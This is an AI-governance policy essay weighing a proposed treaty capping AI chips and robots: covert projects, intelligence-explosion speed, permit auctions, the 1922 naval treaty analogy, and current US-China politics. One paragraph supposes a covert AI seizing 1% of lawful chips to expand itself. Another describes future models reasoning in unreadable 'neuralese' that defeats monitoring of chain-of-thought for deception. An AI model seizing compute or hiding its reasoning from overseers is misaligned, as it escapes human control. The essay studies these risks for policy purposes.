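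Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb datacenters when they detect a violation, without asking a human. This would remove the hesitation but make mistakes much more dangerous. Friedman already fears that such exposed sites would invite a first strike or be destroyed in a false alarm, because they can't survive an attack the way nuclear forces are built to. If governments automate anything, they should start with the chip locks, because they can undo a mistaken lock.

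### A large lawful stock and a small covert project

Plan A gives several reasons to let the stock grow even though this shortens the breakout time. The first is that a large lawful stock makes any covert project weak by comparison. Kokotajlo and his colleagues worked through a scenario in which the Chinese government hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station, and concluded that the hidden project would progress too slowly to overtake the open ones, at least for a few years.

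The table compares 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents with three possible lawful stocks. The last column uses the estimate that ten times the computing power gives five times the speed, and assumes that both sides know the same algorithms and use all their chips for research (own calculations).

| Lawful stock | Hidden share of all chips | Top speed of lawful research compared with the covert project |
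|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 25 times as fast |
| 5 billion | 0.002% | About 1,900 times as fast |
| 10,000 (almost none) | 91% | One-fifth as fast |

The agreement would normally keep lawful developers from going this fast, but the column shows how fast they could go if they discovered a covert project. The figure of 1,900 is an extrapolation far beyond any evidence, but the difference between the first and last rows doesn't depend on it. With almost no lawful chips, even a modest covert project could be the most advanced in the world.

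However, growth doesn't slow the covert project, which has 100,000 chips in all three cases. The project's relative weakness is reassuring if the main fear is that one state will dominate the others. But if the fear is that a covert project will build an AI nobody can control, a large lawful stock helps only if people can use it for defence. Growth may also help the covert project, because Plan A requires developers to publish their algorithms, which the project could then use.

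The premise also assumes that the number of hidden chips stays roughly constant. If governments instead hid a constant share of production, the hidden stock would grow as fast as the lawful one. At 1.5%, the share that Plan A allows for hidden chips, there would be about 76 million hidden chips alongside a lawful stock of 5 billion (own calculation). Letting the stock grow therefore requires tracking new chips very accurately. The assumption of 100,000 hidden chips is not pessimistic either, since Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had already brought several times that number to China by the end of 2025.

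Kokotajlo also makes an argument that holds whatever the size of the permitted stock. People who fear that a small hidden project could reach superintelligence quickly should fear the large existing projects even more. If 100,000 chips could do it in two years, 10 million could do it in about a month at the rate used above (own calculation). But if research depends so heavily on chips that large projects need years, a small covert one would need much longer, and governments would have time to find it.

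In its scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates about a 10% chance that a covert project would develop AI at the level of top human experts before 2040 without being detected. McCluskey finds the underlying guesses about computing power plausible but uncertain, and says the analysis made him more nervous about covert projects.

### Growth, politics and predictability

The next argument, a political one, is that people might tolerate limits on AI for longer if they were getting richer. McCluskey expects a near-complete halt to be less stable than Plan A because the economy would grow much more slowly under a halt, and he notes that Plan A's citizens' dividend, $45,000 in 2032, would remove some of the political risk. Kokotajlo adds that AI at about human level could transform the economy while remaining weak enough to control.

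This benefit would arrive only after the agreement had survived its first few years. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30–50% as large as the one that would follow if governments dismantled the whole AI chip industry. Growth would also create large companies with a strong interest in loosening the limits. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and the pressure not to destroy most of the economy would be far greater. The AI Futures Project thinks there is about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040, so growth doesn't guarantee that it would last.

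The remaining premise is that gains from computing power are easier to foresee than gains from algorithms. Kokotajlo suspects that most of the danger comes from changes in how AI systems work. He thinks a larger model of a familiar kind would be only slightly riskier, while the methods developers use to check and control models might fail on a new design.

His example is the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many current models produce before they answer. Researchers can read it for signs of deception. A future model might instead reason in "neuralese", long strings of numbers with no obvious meaning to a human, because that is more efficient. Suppose the readable design needed ten times as much computing power as the neuralese one. Developers whose stock doubled each year could make up the difference in a little over three years, and those whose stock quadrupled each year could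 do so in less than two. Developers with a fixed stock would have to run a tenth as many models or accept weaker ones (own calculations).

Adding chips is also easier to reverse than improving algorithms, because governments can destroy a datacenter but can't make researchers forget an algorithm. Davidson agrees that adding chips is probably the safer way to make AI more capable, but he points out that somebody will eventually have to learn how to align models that reason in neuralese, unless the world bans them forever.

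### The "dry tinder" argument

Davidson's main objection to growth is that it would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal collapsed. He compares it to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge wooden structures to study it, so that the fire will spread much faster if it gets through. Plan A would pause most progress in algorithms around 2030, just before an intelligence explosion would begin, but keep adding chips. By his calculation, computing power would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, an explosion that would once have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

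Those figures leave out experiments that take a fixed time. If 5% of the work could not be sped up, an explosion would take about a month in 2033 and 19 days in 2040 (own calculation). Most of the loss of time would then come in the first few years, and the later growth would matter much less than Davidson suggests.

Forbidden algorithms would accumulate along with chips. Companies could keep researching algorithms as long as they published them, and governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. A violator could quickly start using all the forbidden ones. More companies and countries would also own enough chips to start an intelligence explosion. Each would have reason to fear that another might go first, so the deal would be more likely to break down, and a breakdown would be more dangerous.

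How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without an agreement. If an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly raise the risk. Davidson contrasts this with a world in which a chip shortage would have prevented any explosion and the risk of extinction was 10%. In that world, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avoid.

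McCluskey replies to this argument by saying that knowledge of alignment may matter more than speed. He expects researchers to learn steadily more about alignment during the agreement, so a later explosion would be safer in that respect even if it was faster. He also doubts that it would automatically go as fast as possible, because people and AIs would have some control over it.

Whether his reply succeeds depends on what researchers have learned. A tested method for training honest AI would still be useful in a two-week race because developers could apply it at once, but general understanding would not be if it took months of experiments to apply to each new system. In the scenario, the stock grows 100-fold by 2033, but alignment becomes a mature science only in 2038. A collapse of the deal would therefore probably be most dangerous in the early or middle 2030s, when chips would be plentiful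 and alignment still poorly understood.

Davidson also worries about who would win such a race. Under Plan A, China nearly catches up with the United States in chips and gets access to the best algorithms. If the deal collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's datacenters, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today.

### Restricting chips and letting algorithms advance

Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, whose staff spent months working on Plan A, prefers a variant he calls Plan A*. Under this variant, governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips. They would expect algorithms to keep improving, but more slowly, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. In the AI Futures Project discussion, he estimates that in many possible worlds the chip restriction alone would delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

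That estimate assumes research would slow greatly. If algorithms kept improving 3x a year, they would increase effective compute 10,000-fold in a little over eight years, as much as Plan A's extra chips would by 2040. For the same gain to take 15 to 30 years, progress would have to slow to between 1.4x and 1.8x a year (own calculations). It is uncertain whether a shortage of chips would slow research that much.

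Davidson favours a similar policy, with a ban on new chip factories and datacenters and a slow, controlled improvement in algorithms. Its main advantage is that if the agreement collapsed, the parties would need years to build more chips, whereas under Plan A they would already have them. He also argues that governments should start with this policy because they could later allow more chips if new algorithms proved hard to align, although construction would take time. Switching in the other direction would mean persuading owners to destroy extremely valuable datacenters.

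The greatest weakness of this policy is that algorithms leak. A spy can steal a new training method much more easily than a shipment of chips, so a covert project would benefit from most of the progress that lawful developers made. Davidson would strengthen security and favour algorithms that work well only on very large numbers of chips. Developers could also design software and hardware together, so that the software runs badly on other chips. Kokotajlo calls the proposal very reasonable and says he would be happy with it, but he still leans towards adding chips because governments can reverse that more easily.

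When Kokotajlo discusses whether a decision can be reversed, he means whether governments could physically undo it, while Davidson means whether they would be willing to. Davidson's meaning seems more relevant to an agreement between governments, since the record of sanctions on Iran suggests that governments put off difficult decisions even when they have the means to act.

### Plan S

The AI Futures Project's main alternative is Plan S, an indefinite, near-complete halt. All major countries would ban AI research, and it would become as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. According to a passage that McCluskey quotes, this would make progress at least ten times slower. He thinks the passage underestimates the difficulty, because the line between legal and illegal research would be unclear and enforcing it would take extensive AI-assisted surveillance. Governments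 would have to act after AI became good enough for this surveillance but before it became too dangerous to stop.

Kokotajlo mainly objects that a halt would eventually end and research would then return to full speed. He adds that open projects under Plan A can adjust their pace to stay ahead of a suspected covert one, while under a halt the covert project would be the only one making progress. But he admits that nobody knows which plan will be politically possible in a few years, and he might support Plan S if it turned out to be more feasible and stable.

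A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion suggested that governments could make the end of a halt less dangerous by destroying many of the existing AI chips, the advanced chip plants and the machines that equip them, and by dispersing the engineers. The idea is that if the agreement later failed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI would take another 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate a new agreement.

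The project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would matter more. It imagined a covert lab in 2040 with algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient than in 2030, only a few years from automating AI research. The participant answered that the chips would probably wear out after about five years, with no factories to replace them. The participant also thought that spies would have a better than 70% chance of finding the lab, and that governments that had blown up their own chip plants would be willing to bomb it.

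He also argued that a covert AI would be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could seize existing machines. Taking control of 1% of 5 billion chips would give it 50 million, or 500 times as many as it started with (own calculation). After a halt, it would have to build datacenters and robots almost from nothing, and other governments would probably notice. This is the best argument against treating the ratio of lawful to hidden chips as a measure of safety, because a large lawful stock protects against a covert project only as long as its owners keep control of it.

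### Robots that could rebuild chip plants

Destroying datacenters would achieve little if the violator could replace them within months. Davidson argues that the parties would therefore have to destroy chip plants too, and then the automated industry that could rebuild those plants. Plan A confines plants and robots to special economic zones partly so that the rival power can reach them. By the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy, which he thinks the United States and China are unlikely to do.

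A cap on robots would limit how fast a violator could rebuild, but McCluskey considers the risk of fast rebuilding small at first. He suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement and adding a cap a year or two later. He thinks the robot cap would be the hardest part to negotiate, and that arguments about it could delay the limits on chips. He also wonders whether a cap would be necessary if robots could be bombed or made to destroy themselves when the deal broke down, but he isn't sure how reliable those methods would be.

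A rough calculation supports his view of the early years. TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction to full production. If 12,000 people had worked on it full time throughout, which is probably too many, they would have put in about 76 million hours. If the number of robots in the United States quadrupled each year and reached Plan A's cap of 80 million in 2032, it would be about 5 million in 2030. If each robot did as much work in an hour as a person, 1% of those 5 million could supply the 76 million hours in about 80 days. In 2032, 1% of the 80 million could supply them in about five days (own calculations).

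So labour would not be the main obstacle even in 2030. The violator would still need lithography machines, and ASML makes only a few dozen of the most advanced ones a year. As long as robots can't make these machines, a country that lost its chip plants would have to wait for new equipment, however many robots it owned. The risk would rise sharply once automated factories could produce the equipment. Governments should watch for that ability at least as closely as they count robots.

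Delaying the robot cap also carries risks. Two years of fourfold annual growth would turn 1.25 million robots into 20 million (own calculation), and manufacturers that expected a cap would have reason to build even faster. China, which leads in robot production, might also be less willing to accept a limit once it had a deal on chips. As a compromise, countries could start registering robots when the chip limits begin and agree in advance on a date or event that starts the cap. If the main deal came into force in 2029, as in the scenario, a cap one or two years later would start in 2030 or 2031, early enough for the labour shock that McCluskey expects around 2031.

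### What the choice depends on

People on all sides of this argument agree that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They disagree about how likely an agreement is to collapse and how much the chips built in the meantime would add to the danger. If everything else is equal, growth is the better choice when

collapse risk with growth × danger after collapse with growth < collapse risk without growth × danger after collapse without growth

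The AI Futures Project puts the chance that Plan A breaks down at 50%. If a race after that would end in disaster 80% of the time, compared with 50% if the stock had stayed fixed, the chance of a breakdown followed by disaster is 40% with a growing stock. Growth is then better only if a deal with a fixed stock would collapse more than 80% of the time. If faster growth in chips raised the danger only from 50% to 55%, it would be better if a fixed-stock deal had more than a 55% chance of collapse (own calculations with invented danger figures).

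Evidence could narrow some of these disagreements before any treaty exists. Developers could test the estimate that ten times the computing power makes research five times faster by giving their research more chips and measuring how much it speeds up. Governments could run trials to see how quickly inspectors notice forbidden training and whether they can be fooled. Experience with registering new chips would show whether the hidden stock stays constant or grows with production.

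It will be harder to find out whether governments would carry out a threat that also destroyed their own datacenters, or how long voters would accept a halt. Kokotajlo estimates a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens, and a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

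## Dividing a limit between countries and firms

Governments would have to divide any worldwide limit on chips or robots into national shares, and each would then have to decide which firms could use its share. Carbon markets offer tested ways of dividing a limit among firms, but there is no accepted way to divide one between rival powers. Friedman argues that Plan A leaves this problem unsolved. To attract China, the plan gives it access to algorithms and time to catch up, and he thinks Washington would find those concessions the hardest to accept. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

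### Five rules for national shares

The table applies five possible rules to the 21.3 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 and the 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The smuggling estimates described earlier imply that China has about 9% of the world's chips. China also has more than 2 million industrial robots, about five times as many as the United States. Each cell lists the United States, China and everyone else, in that order (own calculations).

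| Rule | Share of the limit, % | Chips, millions | Robots, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stock | Chips 75 / 9 / 16; robots 9 / 43 / 48 | 16.0 / 1.9 / 3.4 | 0.4 / 2.0 / 2.3 |
| Population | 4 / 17 / 79 | 0.9 / 3.6 / 16.8 | 0.2 / 0.8 / 3.7 |
| Economic output | 26 / 17 / 57 | 5.5 / 3.6 / 12.1 | 1.2 / 0.8 / 2.7 |
| Equal shares for the two leading powers | 27.5 / 27.5 / 45 | 5.9 / 5.9 / 9.6 | 1.3 / 1.3 / 2.1 |
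| Plan A's negotiated ratio | 35 / 20 / 45 | 7.5 / 4.3 / 9.6 | 1.6 / 0.9 / 2.1 |

Dividing the limit according to existing stock is the easiest rule to start with because nobody has to give anything up. It favours the United States in chips and China in robots, and it holds back every country that started late. Negotiators would also have to decide whether an American company's datacenter in the Gulf counts towards the American share or the host country's.

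Dividing the limit according to population would benefit poorer countries most. India would get slightly more than China. The United States would lose about 95% of its chips, which no American government is likely to accept.

If the limit were divided by economic output, each country's share would depend on how economists measure output. The American economy is about 50% larger than China's at market exchange rates, but China's is larger after adjusting for its lower prices. A country with more robots would also produce more, which would entitle it to still more robots.

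Equal shares for the two leading powers would be simple and would recognize China as an equal of the United States. China's allowance of chips would be about three times its present stock, while the American allowance would be more than 60% below the present American stock. In the table, everyone else gets 45%, as in Plan A, but Europe or India could reasonably ask why only two powers count as leading.

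Under Plan A's ratio, the countries outside the two leading powers gain the most in chips, with their share rising from 16% to 45%. But Hamamoto reports that this share would go mainly to nuclear powers and to countries with datacenters or chip plants, so countries in neither group could expect little. The plan's examples of recipients include Britain, Pakistan and Taiwan.

A limit that rises each year makes all of these changes less painful, because a country's share can shrink without it scrapping anything. If the world limit doubled every year, the United States could go from 75% to 35% of the world's chips by building none for about 13 months. Under the population rule, it would have to build none for about four years (own calculations). A fixed cap would require it to hand over or destroy chips it already owns.

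### Trading chips for robots

The United States leads in chips and China in robots, so each could give up part of its share in one field for a larger share in the other. Under Plan A's ratio, the American share of chips would fall from 75% to 35% and the Chinese share of industrial robots from 43% to 20%, leaving each country with a little under half of its present share in the field it leads. In return, China's share of chips would more than double and the American share of robots would almost quadruple (own calculations).

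This symmetry might make a deal easier to accept, but it depends on counting industrial arms as robots. Chinese firms make most of the world's humanoids, so China would give up more if only humanoids counted. A cap on chips would also probably start to restrict American firms years before a cap on robots restricted Chinese ones, so the United States would have to limit its production first and trust China to keep to its own cap later.

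A right to own robots is also little use to a country that can't get the parts. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China's hold over magnets, batteries and other inputs as a way to disrupt American plans for robots. The United States and its allies have similar power over advanced chips. If countries traded allowances under the chip cap for allowances under the robot cap, each side would therefore have to promise to supply the other, and be free to stop deliveries if the other did.

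McCluskey doubts that the United States and China could agree on how to divide a limit on robots. He sees no Schelling point, an outcome so obvious that people can settle on it without a long argument. The United States would object to shares based on existing numbers. China would object to a limit per person because it would reduce its lead, although only from about five times as many robots as the United States to about four times as many (own calculation). They would also argue over what counts as a robot.

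American politics could make agreement even harder. McCluskey imagines Democrats demanding a strict cap to protect jobs and Republicans demanding a high one to create wealth. He expects American voters to press for limits before 2031 and the Chinese government to feel less pressure. He is unsure whether to give up on an international robot cap. If governments left the robot cap until after the main agreement, as he suggests, the United States would give up its lead in chips before knowing what it would get in return.

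### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

Rival powers have agreed on unequal shares before. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty to end a battleship-building race. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan to 315,000 tons, and France and Italy to 175,000 tons each, a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67.

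The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had proposed that everyone stop building warships and that each country's share be based on its existing strength. This still led to disputes over unfinished ships. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans had listed for scrapping as incomplete. Datacenters and chip plants under construction would cause the same dispute.

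Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%. American codebreakers had read its diplomats' instructions and knew that it would give way. Japan also received a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. This is a useful precedent for trading chips against robots, because the negotiators never had to work out how much tonnage the promise was worth.

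The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers. Navies soon began to build cruisers as close to those limits as they could. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a total, and the London treaty of 1930 set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. A robot cap that left out drones or machine tools could similarly lead countries to build more of them.

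Japan's leaders came to see the ratio as a mark of inferiority. When the United States and Britain refused to grant parity, Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Plan A would give China a share 57% as large as the American one (own calculation), slightly less than Japan accepted in 1922. China's power is growing, as Japan's was, so a fixed ratio would probably not last. A schedule that moved the two shares closer together over ten years might last longer, though it would be harder to get through the US Senate.

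### How auctioned permits would work

A country can divide its share among firms by issuing permits, each of which gives the right to make or run one unit. Suppose a government auctions ten robot permits. Firm A bids $300,000 each for four, firm B bids $250,000 each for four, firm C bids $200,000 each for four and firm D bids $150,000 each for five. The government accepts the highest bids until it runs out of permits, so A and B get four each and C gets two. All three pay the lowest accepted bid, $200,000 per permit, and the government collects $2 million.

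The government then records each permit in a register beside a robot's serial number, and no factory may ship a robot without one. If firm B opens its new plant late, it can sell a spare permit to firm C, which wanted two more. The total stays at ten, but the permits move to the firms that can make the most use of them. When a robot wears out, its owner may use the permit for a replacement if the cap applies to the total stock of robots, but not if it applies to yearly output. Chip permits would work the same way if each covered one H100-equivalent, so a chip twice as powerful as an H100 would need two permits.

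Governments can also give permits away. Under grandfathering, a firm's allowance depends on its past. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, write this as

A = γ · H

where H is the firm's historical level and γ is a factor below 1 that shrinks over time. If γ is 0.9, a firm that used 1,000 units in the past gets 900. Another method, benchmarking, multiplies a firm's current output by a standard for how efficiently it ought to produce. Carbon markets like benchmarking because firms have less reason to move abroad, but a firm that produces more gets more permits. A treaty with a fixed total could therefore not use benchmarking without scaling everyone's allowance down afterwards.

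Bornstein and Bedi want a cap-and-trade system for a different purpose. They want to cut emissions and help academics and small firms, which can't afford as much computing power as the largest companies. Their system would limit the computation that companies use to run AI models and let efficient companies sell the allowances they don't need. More efficient algorithms would serve these goals, but they would weaken the limit in a treaty meant to delay superintelligence, because they raise effective compute.

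Their main example is DeepSeek. They argue that American export controls pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency, and that DeepSeek then matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. If they are right, a cap on chips would give every developer the same incentive, and expensive chip permits would speed up the algorithmic progress that the treaty's other rules are meant to slow.

### What a robot permit would be worth

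In Plan A's scenario, a robot permit costs around $200,000 in 2032. Most of the money from robot and chip permits goes into a citizens' dividend of $45,000 that year. The American cap is 80 million robots. If it had quadrupled from 20 million, the federal government would sell 60 million new permits and collect $12 trillion, more than twice what it now raises in taxes each year.

Hamamoto says that only adults receive the $45,000 dividend, which would cost $12.2 trillion for about 270 million American adults. Robot permits alone would nearly cover that, and chip permits would bring in more. Paying all 340 million Americans, including children, would cost about $15 trillion. The government could cover the part that robot permits didn't by charging a little under $900 for each new H100-equivalent, assuming that the chip cap had also quadrupled to reach 5 billion (own calculations).

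The figures for later years are harder to believe. According to Hamamoto, the dividend reaches about $1 million by 2035, in 2025 dollars, which would cost $270 trillion. If the American economy produced $40 trillion in 2031 and then grew at the scenario's rates, it would produce about $350 trillion in 2035. The dividend would take more than three-quarters of that (own calculation). Machines do about 85% of all work by then, so the government would have to collect nearly all the income they generated.

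A firm should be willing to pay up to the profit it expects from one more robot. If the robot earns E in each year after running costs, the interest rate is r and the robot costs K to buy, the highest sensible price for a permit that lasts five years is

P = E₁/(1 + r) + E₂/(1 + r)² + … + E₅/(1 + r)⁵ − K

A robot that did a $30-an-hour job for 7,000 hours a year would earn $210,000, or about $200,000 after running costs. The table uses a purchase price of $30,000 and an interest rate of 50%. The rate is this high because investors would have many very profitable alternatives in an economy growing that fast (own calculations).

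| Yearly earnings after running costs | Permit price at 10% interest | Permit price at 50% interest |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 in all five years | $728,000 | $317,000 |
| $200,000 at first, halving every year | $297,000 | $169,000 |
| $50,000 in all five years | $160,000 | $57,000 |

McCluskey thinks $200,000 is lower than Plan A's own assumptions imply. He gives no calculation, but he expects the robot cap to slow growth significantly, which would make each extra robot very valuable. The top row supports him if a robot can replace a worker for five years at today's wages. The price makes more sense if wages fall quickly as robots spread, or if an hour of robot work is worth only about 15 minutes of human work, as the scenario's labour figures suggest.

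A firm may also wait for cheaper permits if it expects the cap to quadruple next year. The government could avoid much of this speculation by renting permits for a year at a time. Five yearly payments of about $53,000 would be worth the same as $200,000 at once, at 10% interest (own calculation). Firms would need to borrow less, and the government could withdraw permits more easily if the treaty required it.

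Governments could also let firms buy permits from other countries. Countries would then be paid according to their national shares, while the market determined where the robots worked. Suppose the treaty divided a world limit of 230 million robots by population and the United States still wanted 80 million. It would have to buy about 70 million permits abroad, for some $14 trillion at Plan A's price (own calculation). Under Plan A, most of the money stays at home. Hamamoto reports an average dividend outside the United States of only $1,200 in 2032, which Plan A calls a concession to political reality. Rival powers would probably restrict permit sales between countries, since a country could buy up permits to build a larger arms industry.

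### Whether a cap protects incumbents

Any limit on production makes existing machines more valuable, which helps their owners. Grandfathering makes this worse by giving the largest allowances to the firms that built the most in the past. Auctions are fairer to newcomers, but a rich company could buy extra permits just to keep them from a competitor. Governments could limit how many permits one firm may hold, cancel any left unused for a year, and reserve some for universities and new companies.

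Plan A relies mainly on openness instead. Hamamoto explains that if developers have to publish their algorithms and nobody may race ahead, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. McCluskey expects the leading companies to dislike the plan because it would shrink their market share. That is some evidence against the charge for AI developers, but not for chipmakers, since openness about algorithms would not help a new company compete with Nvidia or TSMC.

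In a survey described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How experts think AI will change the global balance of power*, 43% of respondents thought a binding international treaty would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. The Council suggests they may have been thinking of nuclear treaties. But 53% thought a conflict between the United States and China would have the same effect, so a treaty is not obviously worse for smaller countries than no treaty.

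### Countries outside the agreement

A country that stays out of a chip agreement could keep adding chips while members hold back. If outsiders started with 5% of the world's chips and increased them 3.3-fold a year while members doubled theirs, outsiders would own more than half of all chips in just under six years (own calculation). Members could refuse to sell chips and equipment to outsiders, as the MIRI draft proposes. Members of the Montreal Protocol similarly stopped buying CFCs from countries that had not joined.

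That works for chips as long as the countries with chokepoints take part. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's agreement would begin with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would know how valuable their cooperation was. They could demand security guarantees, exemptions or a share of the profits. For robots, China would hold most of the power to exclude outsiders, which gives the United States another reason to want China in the agreement.

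The import limits in the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier attempt at national allotments, caused a backlash among American allies and partners (CNAS, 2025), and the Trump administration dropped the rule within months. The United States had imposed the limits without offering the countries a vote or a payment, but a treaty could offer both.

Many states are now joining groups led by the United States or China. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a declaration in June 2026 under Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supplies that AI needs. Its members include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that another 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, agreed to found that organization, which China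 had proposed. Although neither group exists to limit production, they could simplify negotiations if each bargained for a share as a bloc and then divided it among its members. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that middle powers pool the capabilities that need scale, which would also strengthen their position in such talks.

### Where the politics stand

The AI Futures Project thinks its plan, Plan A, will probably not happen. Hamamoto reports that five of its authors put the chance at between 3% and 15%, and that all five consider a race at nearly full speed the most likely outcome, at 25–50%. In July, Kokotajlo gave a range of 5–20%, but this included agreements that only resemble Plan A.

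In the project's scenario, an agreement with China comes before serious American regulation, but in August 2026 the project suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies first and extend the rules abroad later. Its ideas included a temporary pause on more capable models and a requirement to use perhaps 70% of computing power to serve customers, neither of which would limit how many chips or robots anyone builds.

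Kokotajlo gave Congress similar advice. According to Hamamoto, he recommended much more transparency and a cut in the share of computing power that leading companies spend on AI research, from around half to something like 10%. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, the text of his remarks to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, Kokotajlo guesses there is about a 50% chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. If they do, an agreement signed in 2029, as in the scenario, could come too late.

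The American government opposes even a voluntary slowdown. In mid-September 2026, President Trump rejected a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to pace its progress, saying that America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, adds that Amodei concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable. Earlier that month, all G20 members, including China, endorsed non-binding American guidelines that favour light regulation, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Several AI companies have called for a global standards body led by the United States, but Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, writes that the government has dismissed such calls.

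China has shown no more interest in limiting production. Hsiao reports that Xi Jinping offered developing countries a Chinese-led network for open-source AI at the BRICS summit in New Delhi that September. Friedman thinks that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks of superintelligence and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an agreement that opened their research to inspectors. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China may not think it needs a deal to save it from decline, because it trails by perhaps eight months in AI models but leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. The AI Futures Project replied that whoever is falling behind has more reason to want an agreement, so the United States would become keener if China caught up.

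Talks between the two governments are much narrower. Their next exchange on AI was due by November 2026. In early October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States would propose a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Such a system would not limit how many chips or robots either country could build, but it fits the gradual approach that Friedman prefers, which would begin with narrow obligations and limited inspections and treat Plan A as a distant possible endpoint.
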